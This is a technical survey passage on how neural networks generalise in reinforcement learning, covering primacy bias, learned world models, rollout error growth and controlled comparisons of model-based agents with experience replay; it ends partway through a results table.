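What a network learns first can affect how it later generalises. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a mountain-car experiment in which networks first learned rapidly varying targets and then trained on the correct value function. These networks interpolated badly between the training states.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's early data and value estimates can have a lasting influence on what it learns. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues gave the name "primacy bias" to the tendency to overfit early experience. One remedy is to periodically replace some of the network's learned weights with new random ones while keeping the agent's stored transitions. If the new network does better on the same transitions, the old network was limited by its training history, not by the data.

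Bu and colleagues tested resets of the value network in HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step. After 60,000 steps, the agents with resets were ahead in all six paired runs. Neither group diverged, so the resets must have done more than prevent runaway values. However, the agents kept collecting data, so the two groups' later experience differed. The test also doesn't separate the influence of early data from other effects of long training. Some failures had previously been blamed on overfitting to early data, but an earlier study by Hussing and colleagues attributed them to diverging values.

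Another approach is to change the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales the activity within a layer for each input, which limits how large its outputs can become. Bu and colleagues compared 32 pairs of runs with and without layer normalisation in Walker2d, using four updates per step. Seventeen of the networks without it diverged, while none of the normalised ones did. SimBa, a design for large value networks, also relies on normalisation.

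The normalised networks were more stable but finished with a lower median return. Using large networks without normalisation was a deliberate stress test. Networks with two layers of 256 units, trained on smaller batches, kept their values bounded in Walker2d for 40,000 steps without normalisation, even with 16 updates per step.

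## Which models of the dynamics neural networks learn

A dynamics model can supply transitions missing from the data, but the model is usually a neural network too, with its own biases. As in the two-bit problem, the model's rollouts improve the value function only if the network generalises correctly to transitions outside its training data.

More data of the same kind may not help. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, can produce this motion, and so can a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance, if each causes an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. Even an endless, noiseless recording of the circle can't distinguish the two laws. If the object starts from rest at distance 2, however, its initial acceleration is 1/4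 under gravity and 2 under the spring force. The acceleration that a network trained only on the circle predicts for this case is determined by its inductive bias.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Researchers often call a learned dynamics model a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict sequences accurately also generalise according to the rules that produced the sequences. Their "inductive bias probe" trains copies of a network on many small new tasks and compares the copies' predictions for different inputs.

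In the simplest case, the sequences are walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The walks "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next move. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled walks, and recorded its labels for other walks. They did this 100 times. A network that generalises by position should give two walks the same label whenever they end at the same position, and should often give them different labels when they end at different positions. A separate score measures each property, and is 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one.

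The networks' top predictions for the next move were always legal, but a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did best of the five architectures, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board, at least 99% of top predictions were legal, but the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.80.

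Part of the explanation may be that different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, and the other architectures showed the same pattern. The networks apparently retained mainly the information needed to predict the next move.

In the largest experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets don't move. But when the researchers trained copies of it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

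They also trained the network to predict gravitational force. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, it predicted the other forces poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true state.

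That comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, which receives the masses directly. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer can't infer that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies whose masses came from the same range, and the formula was still wrong.

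These results matter for value learning because a value function is also a function of the state. In Othello, networks with better probe scores tended to learn new functions of the board more accurately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and measure.

### The effect of inputs and context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial vector. The vectors of neighbouring bins were therefore no more similar at first than those of distant bins, and training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout of the coordinates from these vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate coordinates, the network can't compute the distance that the force depends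 on.

Using continuous coordinates removed this problem, but the network still didn't represent the force accurately when it received 100 past positions. A linear readout of the force from its hidden layers had an R² of about 0.9, compared with 0.998 for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse. With only two past positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to estimate the planet's velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next. With a long history, the network can instead fit an ellipse and continue it.

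The network with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would have favoured the network that represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset with a single solar mass and did not repeat the inductive bias probe. A linear readout shows that the information is present, but not that the network would use it in a new task.

A dynamics model for a Markov decision process normally receives only the current state and action. When observations leave out part of the state, such as velocities, the designer has to choose how much history to give the model, and this choice can affect which dynamics the network learns.

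### Transitions that follow from the data

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested networks on missing transitions that had only one correct answer. One of their worlds has 1,024 states with arbitrary labels, and the actions "left" and "right" undo each other, so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right leads from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson removed 10% of one action's transitions, all of which could be deduced from the remaining data and this rule, and trained networks on two-step paths without stating the rule.

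Detkov and Thomson first used ordinary next-state training, which gives the network the current state and action at every step. The networks learned all the training transitions but predicted less than 1% of the missing ones correctly. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. They then trained networks on the same paths but left the middle state out of the input, so the network had to predict both the middle and final states from the starting state and the actions. This compositional training raised accuracy on missing transitions to 96%, averaged over three kinds of rule and several architectures.

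A linear model suggests why. It represents each state s by a vector x_s and each action by a matrix, L for left and R for right. If left leads from s to t, next-state training requires only that Lx_s produce the correct output, so Lx_s can differ from x_t, the vector the network uses when t is the input. In compositional training, the network applies the second action directly to Lx_s and must get the same answer as it would from x_t, which encourages Lx_s = x_t. If such equations hold for enough states, paths that go left and then right, returning to their starting state, imply RL = I, the identity matrix. The missing transition, right from t to s, then follows because Rx_t = RLx_s = x_s.

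Both cases use the same data, so the difference comes from the training objective. But the networks had most of the transitions in each world, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when data are scarce. Compositional training also worked poorly when an inference depended on other missing transitions. In a separate test, accuracy was 95% for transitions that followed directly from the data, 49% for those that needed one intermediate inference and 15% for those that needed two.

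Similarity between states can partly make up for the weakness of next-state training. When Detkov and Thomson used images from a simulated room, next-state models predicted about half of the missing transitions correctly. A baseline that only shifted the current image did almost as well, at 41% to 44%. Compositional training reached 83% for opposite moves and 93% for moves whose order doesn't matter.

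Models trained on expert data can also fail because their predictions hardly depend on the action. In the Push-T task in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to push a block to a target. The expert nearly always moves towards the block when far from it, so a network can predict the next state without using the action. Models trained on these data did poorly when the agent had to avoid the block instead, although the new task used familiar positions and movements. Predictions got worse in the benchmark's new tasks even when the networks received the true state instead of images, so poor image processing can't be the only cause.

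This failure is especially harmful for action values. If a model predicts the same next state for every action, the estimates r + γV(s′) can differ only in the immediate reward.

### What enters a latent state

A latent-variable model compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this state as a summary of the information needed to predict the future. Training doesn't guarantee that the state contains everything relevant.

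In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) separates three questions about any piece of information. Reachability is whether the training signals are enough to identify it. Admission is whether it can be recovered from the trained latent state. Assignment is which training signal the latent state gets it from, if several could supply it.

In one experiment, images depended on four hidden quantities and a much more prominent distracting pattern. Vakalis trained the model to reconstruct the images and also to predict between one and four independent combinations of the hidden quantities. The latent state encoded as many hidden quantities as there were combinations to predict. The same happened when the targets were values. This fits the earlier finding that values for many goals contain more information about the dynamics than values for one. Giving a single target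 more weight didn't add a second quantity to the latent state. In another environment, where every observation clearly showed the relevant quantities, reconstruction alone was enough for the latent state to encode them, and value targets added nothing.

A model can also fail to learn information that is available in its inputs. In another environment, a simple statistic of the input sequence predicted a hidden coefficient with an R² of 0.81, but Vakalis couldn't recover the coefficient from any part of the latent state. Using the coefficient would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. When the model also had to predict the coefficient directly, the latent state did encode it, although one of two runs needed ten times the usual weight on this target. A quantity with little effect on next-step predictions can therefore be missing from the model even if it has a large effect on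 long-term reward.

It was also hard to predict which source of information the latent state would draw on. When a quantity was available both from single images and from the object's response to actions, the latent state got it from the images, even when losing the information about responses would have raised the loss more. In a borderline case, 9 of 20 runs with the same architecture and data learned the quantity from the responses. These experiments measured what the latent state contained, not whether the model correctly predicted how that state would change.

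### Building in factored dynamics

A plain feedforward model takes the whole state and action as one input, and any part of the input can affect any part of the prediction. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such models monolithic. Many latent-variable models are also monolithic, though the kind of latent variable, Gaussian or categorical, can affect how well they generalise. Modular models assume that the dynamics are factored. A common version represents each object with a separate vector, or slot, and uses the same small networks to update every object and every pairwise interaction.

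*Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this assumption helps with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained five objects from a library of 10 or 20, and each action moved one object. The training scenes used 100 of the possible combinations, which numbered 252 with 10 objects and 15,504 with 20, and the test scenes used others.

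The table shows how highly each model ranked the true state among alternatives, where 100 means it was always first. Each cell gives scores for one step in new scenes, five steps in new scenes, and five steps in the training scenes.

| Model | 10 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| One slot per library object, linked to its actions | 100 / 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 100 |
| Five slots, learned links to actions | 98.5 / 84.2 / 96.9 | 99.7 / 75.1 / 98.0 |
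| Five slots, no reliable links to actions | 80.4 / 43.7 / 100 | 70.8 / 32.2 / 100 |
| Plain feedforward network | 81.4 / 55.0 / 96.6 | 25.8 / 11.2 / 41.5 |

With 10 objects, the plain network fitted the training scenes well but generalised poorly. With 20, it also fitted the training scenes poorly, so its low test score doesn't measure generalisation alone. Adding slots wasn't enough either, because without reliable links between actions and objects, a model could memorise the links in the training scenes but not apply them in new ones. The most accurate design assumed the most about the problem and used the most memory, and it ran out of memory with 30 objects.

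The modular design helps less when the new combinations don't match its modules. Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, tested a similar object-based model, which had separate slots for objects but nothing in its design to separate colour from shape. When objects had new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, the slots began to mix several objects, and an action on one object changed the predictions for others.

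A factored model can do worse than an ordinary one. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026), an early factored model reconstructed individual observations more accurately than a matched control but had larger errors on held-out combinations. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang and Priye (2026) built general physical laws into a model and let it learn the details. Its error under an unfamiliar change to the system was 2 to 17 times smaller than a linear model's. But when the designers hadn't specified how a change would affect the equations, the model's errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions.

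In image question answering, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that object-based designs generalised better from few images, while ordinary image encoders caught up or did better only with enough varied data. A modular design isn't always necessary, since Young and colleagues found that an ordinary network could learn factored dynamics in a maze.

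### How errors grow over a rollout

Small errors add up because each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next. If every step has an independent 1% chance of error, and the model never recovers from one, about 90% of ten-step rollouts (0.99¹⁰) and 37% of hundred-step rollouts (0.99¹⁰⁰) end in the correct state.

A model's error rate can rise during a rollout because it takes its own predictions as input, and these differ from the inputs it was trained on. In Zhao and colleagues' test with 20 objects, the model with learned links scored 99.7 after one step. If its error rate had stayed the same, it would have scored at least 97 after five steps, but it scored 75.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that once the model misses an object, all its later predictions are likely to be wrong.

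For continuous states, growth also depends on the environment. Suppose each prediction adds an error of ε in the same direction, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by c. After H steps, the total error is

ε(1 + c + c² + … + c^(H−1)).

If each prediction step multiplies the existing error by c and adds a new error of ε, the total error never exceeds 10ε with c = 0.9. After 100 steps, it is 100ε with c = 1 and about 138,000ε with c = 1.1. Liu and colleagues found that small errors in continuous coordinates could send a simulated planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding moderate noise to the training inputs made the predictions much more stable, because the network learned to predict the true next position from slightly wrong earlier ones.

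Some failures over a long horizon come from choosing the wrong actions rather than from mispredicting their effects. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that the accuracy of models that simulate program execution fell sharply with the number of steps. But when given the correct operation at each step, the models tracked the program's state for hundreds of steps. The main problem was that they generated wrong operations. In a reinforcement learning rollout, the agent's policy chooses the actions, so this source of error is usually absent.

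A wrong prediction harms the value function only if it changes the predicted rewards or leads to a state with a different value. In the small grid without walls, predicting the wrong cell does no harm if that cell is equally far from the goal. Suppose instead that a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the model has a 1% chance per step of wrongly predicting a state from which no more reward follows. The model's value V then satisfies

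V = 1 + 0.99γV.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the true value is 10 and the model's is about 9.2. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's is about 50. The same error rate causes a larger underestimate when distant rewards count for more.

Shorter rollouts don't necessarily remove this error. If all the training targets come from the model, TD learning on one-step rollouts converges to the same wrong values as longer rollouts, because each state's value estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. Short rollouts from recorded states can still help by keeping the model's inputs close to its training data, and training on real transitions as well can correct some of the errors.

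Errors do more harm when the agent uses the model to choose actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the model's errors independently make each appear to be worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is then +1 in 99.9% of cases, so the agent almost always picks an action that the model overrates. An agent that can try the action in the real environment may be able to correct the model from the result, but an agent with a fixed dataset cannot.

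Detkov and Thomson found that, in simulated homes, agents that planned with a next-state model failed on 40% of the test goals, partly because their plans relied on predicted transitions that don't exist. Agents that planned using only the recorded transitions failed on 4%.

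## Controlled experiments comparing a learned model with replayed data

Researchers measure the effect of imagined transitions from a dynamics model by training the same agent with and without them. The most careful studies also use the same number of value updates in both cases. Imagined transitions help mainly when they supply correct Bellman equations that the data lack.

### What an imagined transition adds

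Each transition in a batch adds one term to the gradient update, equal to its TD error times the gradient of the value estimate at its starting state and action. When the TD error reaches zero, the term vanishes and the Bellman equation holds for that transition. The recorded data supply one such equation for each state-action pair where a transition starts. If a pair appears only in the targets, its value depends on the initial weights and on how far the kernel spreads updates from other pairs. An imagined transition that starts from such a pair adds a gradient term and a Bellman equation for it.

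The three-by-three grid shows the difference. The goal is in the top left corner, each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose walls fill the left and centre cells of the middle row. From the bottom middle cell, the agent must go right and around the walls, which takes five steps, so moving right is worth −4.10. Moving up hits the centre wall and leaves the agent in place, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−4.10) = −4.69.

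Suppose the data for this maze contain only the move to the right from that cell. The network's estimate for moving up might come from mazes with an open centre, where that move is worth −2.71, and the data provide no target to correct it. The agent then chooses to move up, into the wall. The error also spreads, because Q-learning uses the highest action value in a cell to compute the target for moves into it. Moving right from the bottom left corner gets the target −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44 instead of −4.69.

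A model that correctly predicts the collision adds the missing equation, Q(up) = −1 + 0.9 max Q, where the maximum is over the actions in the same cell. Because moving right has a value of −4.10, the only solution is Q(up) = −4.69, whatever the initial weights. If the model instead predicts that the agent enters the centre cell, which the network values at −1.9, training on the imagined transition keeps Q(up) at the wrong value of −2.71, and further training on the model's output won't correct it.

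An imagined transition can also introduce a new unknown, the value of the state where it ends. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and from short rollouts that start at recorded states. Some states can be reached only at the last step of a rollout, so their values are used as targets but never trained directly.

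Sims and colleagues ran a simple test in which the state was a point on a plane and each action shifted it. The rollouts used the true dynamics but lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward a state at the edge of the rollouts' reach regardless of the reward. When they supplied the correct values only at such edge states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

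The same failure occurred in simulated robots. An existing method that penalises uncertain predictions scored between 88 and 115 on three datasets for the Walker2d robot. With the true dynamics in place of the learned model, it scored below 8 on all three. The true dynamics have no uncertainty to penalise, so the penalty disappears, and it had apparently been keeping the agent away from the edge states. A version that instead used the lowest estimate from several value networks as its target scored between 86 and 104 with the true dynamics. However, the first method's scores barely changed on two of the three datasets for the HalfCheetah robot.

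### The three-by-three maze

Young and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network would learn a model good enough to supply the missing equations. They used the same small grid, with walls that stayed in place during an episode. The input listed the agent's cell, the goal's cell, and whether each cell contained a wall.

Every training set included all possible transitions in the eight mazes with a single wall. With seven open cells besides the goal and five actions in each, that makes 280 transitions. The test mazes had two walls, and the training sets differed in how much they contained from these mazes:

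- every transition
- only the moves along the path to the goal
- only the five actions in the cell furthest from the goal
- nothing.

Three agents learned from each set with DQN. One trained on the recorded transitions, one on one-step rollouts from a learned model, and one on ten-step rollouts from a learned model. All rollouts started from recorded states. Every value update used 320 transitions, recorded or imagined, and training lasted a million steps. Each agent had 30 runs per set, with different random seeds. An agent counted as failing if, in at least one cell of a test maze, most of its 30 runs preferred a wrong action.

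| Data from the two-wall mazes | Recorded data only | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Furthest cell only | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model adds no equations when the replayed data include every transition. If the data include only the transitions along the path, the agent without a model has to generalise from the single-wall mazes, which are misleading. In all eight, moving up from the bottom middle cell is better than moving right. This is true even when the wall is in the centre, because bumping into it only wastes a step, while moving right wastes a step and takes the agent further from the goal. As a result, the value network wrongly favours moving up in a two-wall maze where the agent must go right. One-step model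 rollouts correct this by trying the other actions in each cell on the path.

If the data cover only the furthest cell, they already contain all five of its actions, so a one-step rollout can only reproduce them. A ten-step rollout can leave that cell and reach the rest of the path. If there are no data from the test mazes, no rollout starts in one, so even a good model doesn't help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation in Dyna agents generally, because they usually generate transitions only from states they have visited. Young and colleagues suggest either generating plausible new starting states or planning with the model when choosing an action.

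The model was a plain feedforward network with three hidden layers of 200 units, and nothing in its design made its predictions of a move's effect independent of distant walls. It could have learned arbitrary predictions for mazes with two walls, but it predicted the agent's position in them almost perfectly. The researchers' conjecture about gradient descent depends on this preference for factored dynamics.

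However, the test was easy for the model. Each wall had its own entry in the input, and the training data included every move next to every wall, so only the combination of two walls was new. The experiment also measured which actions the agents preferred rather than the accuracy of their value estimates.

### Agents that collect their own data

Young and colleagues then compared agents that explore for themselves, in three environments chosen to favour a learned model:

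- In ProcMaze, the agent has to reach a goal in a maze that changes every episode.
- In ButtonGrid, the agent walks over buttons on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Each visit switches a button on or off, and the agent earns a reward when all of them are on.
- In PanFlute, each of n actions lights the bottom cell of its own pipe, and the light moves up one cell per step. The agent earns a reward only if the ends of all the pipes light up together. The pipes differ in length, so this requires choosing the n actions in one particular order.

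Each environment has simple factored dynamics but rarely rewards random behaviour. With nine pipes, a random sequence of nine actions is correct about once in 387 million tries. The researchers therefore made rewarding events occasionally happen spontaneously, for example by lighting all the pipe ends, so that every agent could learn what a rewarding event looks like.

Every value update again used 320 transitions, either from the replay buffer or from 32 ten-step rollouts. In the high-data setting, the agents took a million steps with one update per step. In the low-data setting, they took 100,000 steps with ten updates per step, so both settings had a million updates in total. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration separately for each agent at a middle level of difficulty, with 30 seeds per combination. The model-based agents used more computation overall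 because they also had to train their models and generate the rollouts.

The simple feedforward model beat replay on the harder versions of ProcMaze and ButtonGrid, and its advantage was larger with less data. A model with categorical latent variables also beat replay when data were plentiful, but it became much worse when data were scarce. The researchers suggest that it needed more data than the simple model because its class of predictions was more flexible. A model with Gaussian latent variables did poorly in both environments.

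In ButtonGrid with one or three buttons, the simple model did much worse in the high-data setting than in the low-data one, even though the additional data was of the same kind. The model likely underfit, because the high-data setting trained it fewer times on each example.

Ten-step rollouts were much better than one-step rollouts in ProcMaze and PanFlute, even when both used the same number of imagined transitions. In ButtonGrid, ten-step rollouts were generally better when data were scarce, but one-step rollouts did better with few buttons and plenty of data.

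In OpenGrid, unlike in the other environments, the simple model did worse than replay, and the gap widened as the grid grew. OpenGrid is an empty grid with a goal in one corner. The input identifies each cell by a separate entry, so a transition in one cell contains no information about any other cell. A model can only memorise the recorded transitions, which the replay buffer already stores without error. Generating more training examples did not help here, so the model's advantage in the other environments depends on structure that it can learn.

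Removing the spontaneous rewards generally hurt the model-based agent. Without them, replay did better than the simple model in PanFlute when data was plentiful. A model can't supply correct equations about rewards that never appear in its training data.

### Learned models that beat the true one

As a benchmark, Young and colleagues also trained an agent on rollouts from the environment's exact dynamics. In the harder versions of PanFlute, agents using the simple or Gaussian model did better than this agent, even though their models contained errors.

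The true reward is zero unless every pipe end is lit. A network trained on few rewards may instead predict a reward that rises gradually with the number of lit ends. The agent can then learn to light more and more ends until it finds the full sequence.

The researchers checked this explanation with nine pipes. After 10,000 steps, the learned models did predict smoother rewards than the true ones. The Gaussian model also smoothed the dynamics, because it gave a noticeable probability to all the ends lighting up when only most of them would.

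In another test, they froze copies of the simple model at different stages of its training and used each copy to train a new agent's value function. Agents trained with copies from an intermediate stage reached near-optimal behaviour fastest. As the model trained longer, it predicted smaller rewards for states with six lit ends and became less useful for training a new agent.

The imagined rewards help because they lead the agent towards states where it can collect better data. They impose Bellman equations that the correct value function doesn't satisfy, so the benefit doesn't come from narrowing the set of candidate value functions. A higher score for a model-based agent is therefore weak evidence that its values are better constrained, unless the experiment controls for exploration. The maze experiment does, because all of its agents learned from fixed data.

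### The case for replay

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, agreed with Lin that replay already provides most of what a model offers. If an agent uses a perfect model only to reproduce recorded transitions, the updates are identical to those from replay. An imperfect model used in this way should do no better than the data, and it costs more to run.

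In a small maze, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a replay agent with a Dyna agent whose model was a neural network. Both agents improved similarly as they made more updates per step. The Dyna agent applied its model only to recorded state-action pairs, so the model could not add an equation for a new pair.

A model used in this way can also make learning unstable. When an agent replays complete episodes uniformly, the states it updates match the states that appear in its targets, and linear TD learning is stable. A learned model can break this match. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states whose values are w and 2w. The discount factor is 0.99 and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. If both states are equally common in the buffer and equally likely to come next, TD learning shrinks w towards zero. But if the model puts the probability of moving to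 the first state at 30% instead of 50%, each update makes w larger on average.

The mismatch causes the divergence, and even a perfect model can produce it. With the true probabilities, learning diverges if more than about 68% of updates start from the first state. Longer rollouts reduce the problem if the agent also updates the states that the model generates, although these states may become less realistic as the rollout continues.

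The paper's main experiment used Atari games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) had introduced SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy only on data generated by its learned model. SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, a replay-based agent, in nearly all the games, and more than ten times faster in a few. The SimPLe team had tuned Rainbow for the comparison, but Rainbow was developed for runs of 50 million interactions, about 500 times as many as SimPLe had.

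van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted Rainbow's original settings for the smaller budget. It made an update after every step instead of every fourth, added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before bootstrapping, and started learning earlier. It also had a smaller network.

| | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with each game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Transitions sampled for training | 15.2 million imagined | 3.2 million replayed |
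| Games with the higher mean score | 10 | 16 |

The adjusted Rainbow reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, and its final median was about 25% higher. It had 17 wins according to the paper's text, but 16 according to its table of scores. The agent performed much worse when it updated only every fourth step, even with batches four times as large.

*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with another retuned Rainbow. It attributed SimPLe's earlier advantage to more network updates, almost four times as many as the retuned agent made.

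These results remove the evidence that SimPLe's model made it more efficient than replay. They don't isolate the effect of imagined data, because SimPLe and Rainbow use different learning algorithms. Their relative scores also varied widely by game. In Pong, where a random policy scores −20.7, SimPLe scored 5.2 and Rainbow −19.3. In Hero, Rainbow scored 6,857 and SimPLe 1,295.

Young and colleagues replied that a model can help even when all its rollouts start from recorded states, if the environment has structure the model can learn. Their maze results fit both positions. One-step rollouts added nothing when the data contained every action from the starting cell, as expected from their equivalence with replay. They helped along the path to the goal, where the model could be used to try actions missing from the data. The argument for replay is strongest when the model only repeats recorded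 state-action pairs, and weaker when the agent uses the model to predict the results of other actions or to look several steps ahead.

van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be more useful in other roles. An agent can plan ahead to choose its next action and then learn from what really happens, so a wrong prediction doesn't enter its values directly. A model can also run backwards and predict which state and action came before a recorded state. A forward error puts a wrong target on a real state, while a backward error often changes the value of a state that doesn't exist. In a four-room grid with tabular models, backward updates led to faster learning than forward ones. With deterministic moves, however, they did slightly worse than replay late in training.

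### Later tests on simulated robots

Since 2023, researchers have tested the idea of missing equations in simulated robots, where actions are continuous and no dataset covers them all. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) first measured how well a value network generalises to actions its current policy would choose. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and kept 5% of its transitions out of training. They reset the simulator to the states in these transitions and tried the current policy's actions there. The network's TD loss was higher for the policy's actions than for the held-out recorded actions, and both were higher than its training loss.

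The remedy was to replace 5% of each training batch with one-step predictions from a learned model, each starting at a recorded state and using the current policy's action. This closed the gap between new and recorded actions and removed the overestimated values seen early in training. With up to 16 updates per environment step, agents trained without the predictions stagnated or got worse on the dog tasks, while agents trained with them improved or stayed level.

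Two further tests support the explanation. When the imagined transitions used random actions instead of the policy's, performance fell almost to the level of the agent without imagined data. The extra equations thus helped only at the state-action pairs whose values the targets used, where Kumar and colleagues had also found the problem. The benefit also shrank steadily as the model got smaller. The comparison is fairly clean because the agent without imagined data still trained the model and used its features.

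Voelcker and colleagues also suggest why a model might generalise better than a value network here. The policy is optimised to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose actions whose values the network overestimates. The model's errors don't depend on that optimisation in the same way.

Other experiments on similar robots had the opposite result. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, examined MBPO, which adds short rollouts from a learned model to soft actor-critic and by default takes 95% of each batch from them. MBPO learned faster than soft actor-critic on six OpenAI Gym tasks but brought no improvement on fifteen DeepMind Control Suite tasks, although both collections use the same physics engine. On six of the fifteen, the agent never got better than its random starting policy.

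Replacing the learned model with the simulator let the agent learn tasks on which it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it did not consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic. The simulator's transitions were all correct, so model error can't fully explain the agent's poor performance. Periodically resetting the agent's value and policy networks helped on some tasks, but soft actor-critic with the same resets did even better.

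In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to the learned model's reward predictions. One network predicted both the change in state and the reward, which had very different numerical scales. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, reward errors contributed too little to the training loss, and the network predicted rewards close to zero.

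Such predictions can strongly affect the learned values. Suppose every step truly earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If 95% of the training transitions are imagined, with a reward of 0, and the other 5% are real, with the correct reward, the average reward is 0.05 and TD learning settles at a value of 5.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the reward and next-state targets separately and trained the model to predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. The second change greatly reduced the uncertainty in the model's predictions. With both changes, the model-based agent beat soft actor-critic on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. Neither change was enough alone. Two variants of MBPO that filter or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on the standing task until they included both changes.

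The model-based agent still failed on two tasks, both with a one-legged hopping robot. The robot's foot sensor reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's Gaussian predictions fit such jumps badly. Without the sensor reading, the agent matched soft actor-critic at standing but still did worse at hopping.

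## Comparisons on larger tasks

Agents for harder tasks often use a dynamics model to plan, to train a value network's features through prediction, or only to choose actions, rather than to generate training data for the value function. Many of these agents learn from less data than agents without a model, but they usually differ from those agents in several ways, so the cause of the improvement is harder to identify than in the small mazes.

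### Planning and value learning from fixed data

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared planning with value learning on recordings that contain observations and actions but no rewards. They generated 23 datasets in two simulated navigation environments, varying the amount and quality of the data and the layout of the walls. The agents received their goals only at test time.

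The planner, PLDM, consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and a predictor uses this vector and an action to predict the vector of the next image. Training reduces the distance between predicted and actual vectors over several steps. Giving every image the same vector would make this distance zero, so extra loss terms force the vectors to vary. To reach a goal, PLDM samples many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and favours those whose predicted vectors are closest to the goal's vector. It takes the first action, then plans again. It has no policy network or value function.

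Four of the other methods train a policy that receives the goal as an extra input. GCIQL and HIQL learn values for reaching each goal, and HIQL also proposes intermediate goals. CRL learns which goals tend to follow a given state and action, and GCBC imitates the recorded actions. The fifth method, HILP, learns a vector for each state so that the distance between two vectors matches the number of steps between their states. It then trains a policy to move in any chosen direction in this vector space. The distances work much like a value function because they estimate how many steps remain to a goal.

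In the first environment, a wall with one door separates two rooms, and the agent has to reach a point in the other room. The standard dataset has 3 million transitions, and about 35% of its episodes pass through the door. Another dataset of the same size has no episodes that pass through it. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Good data | No episode passes through the door |
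|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6 | 34.4 |

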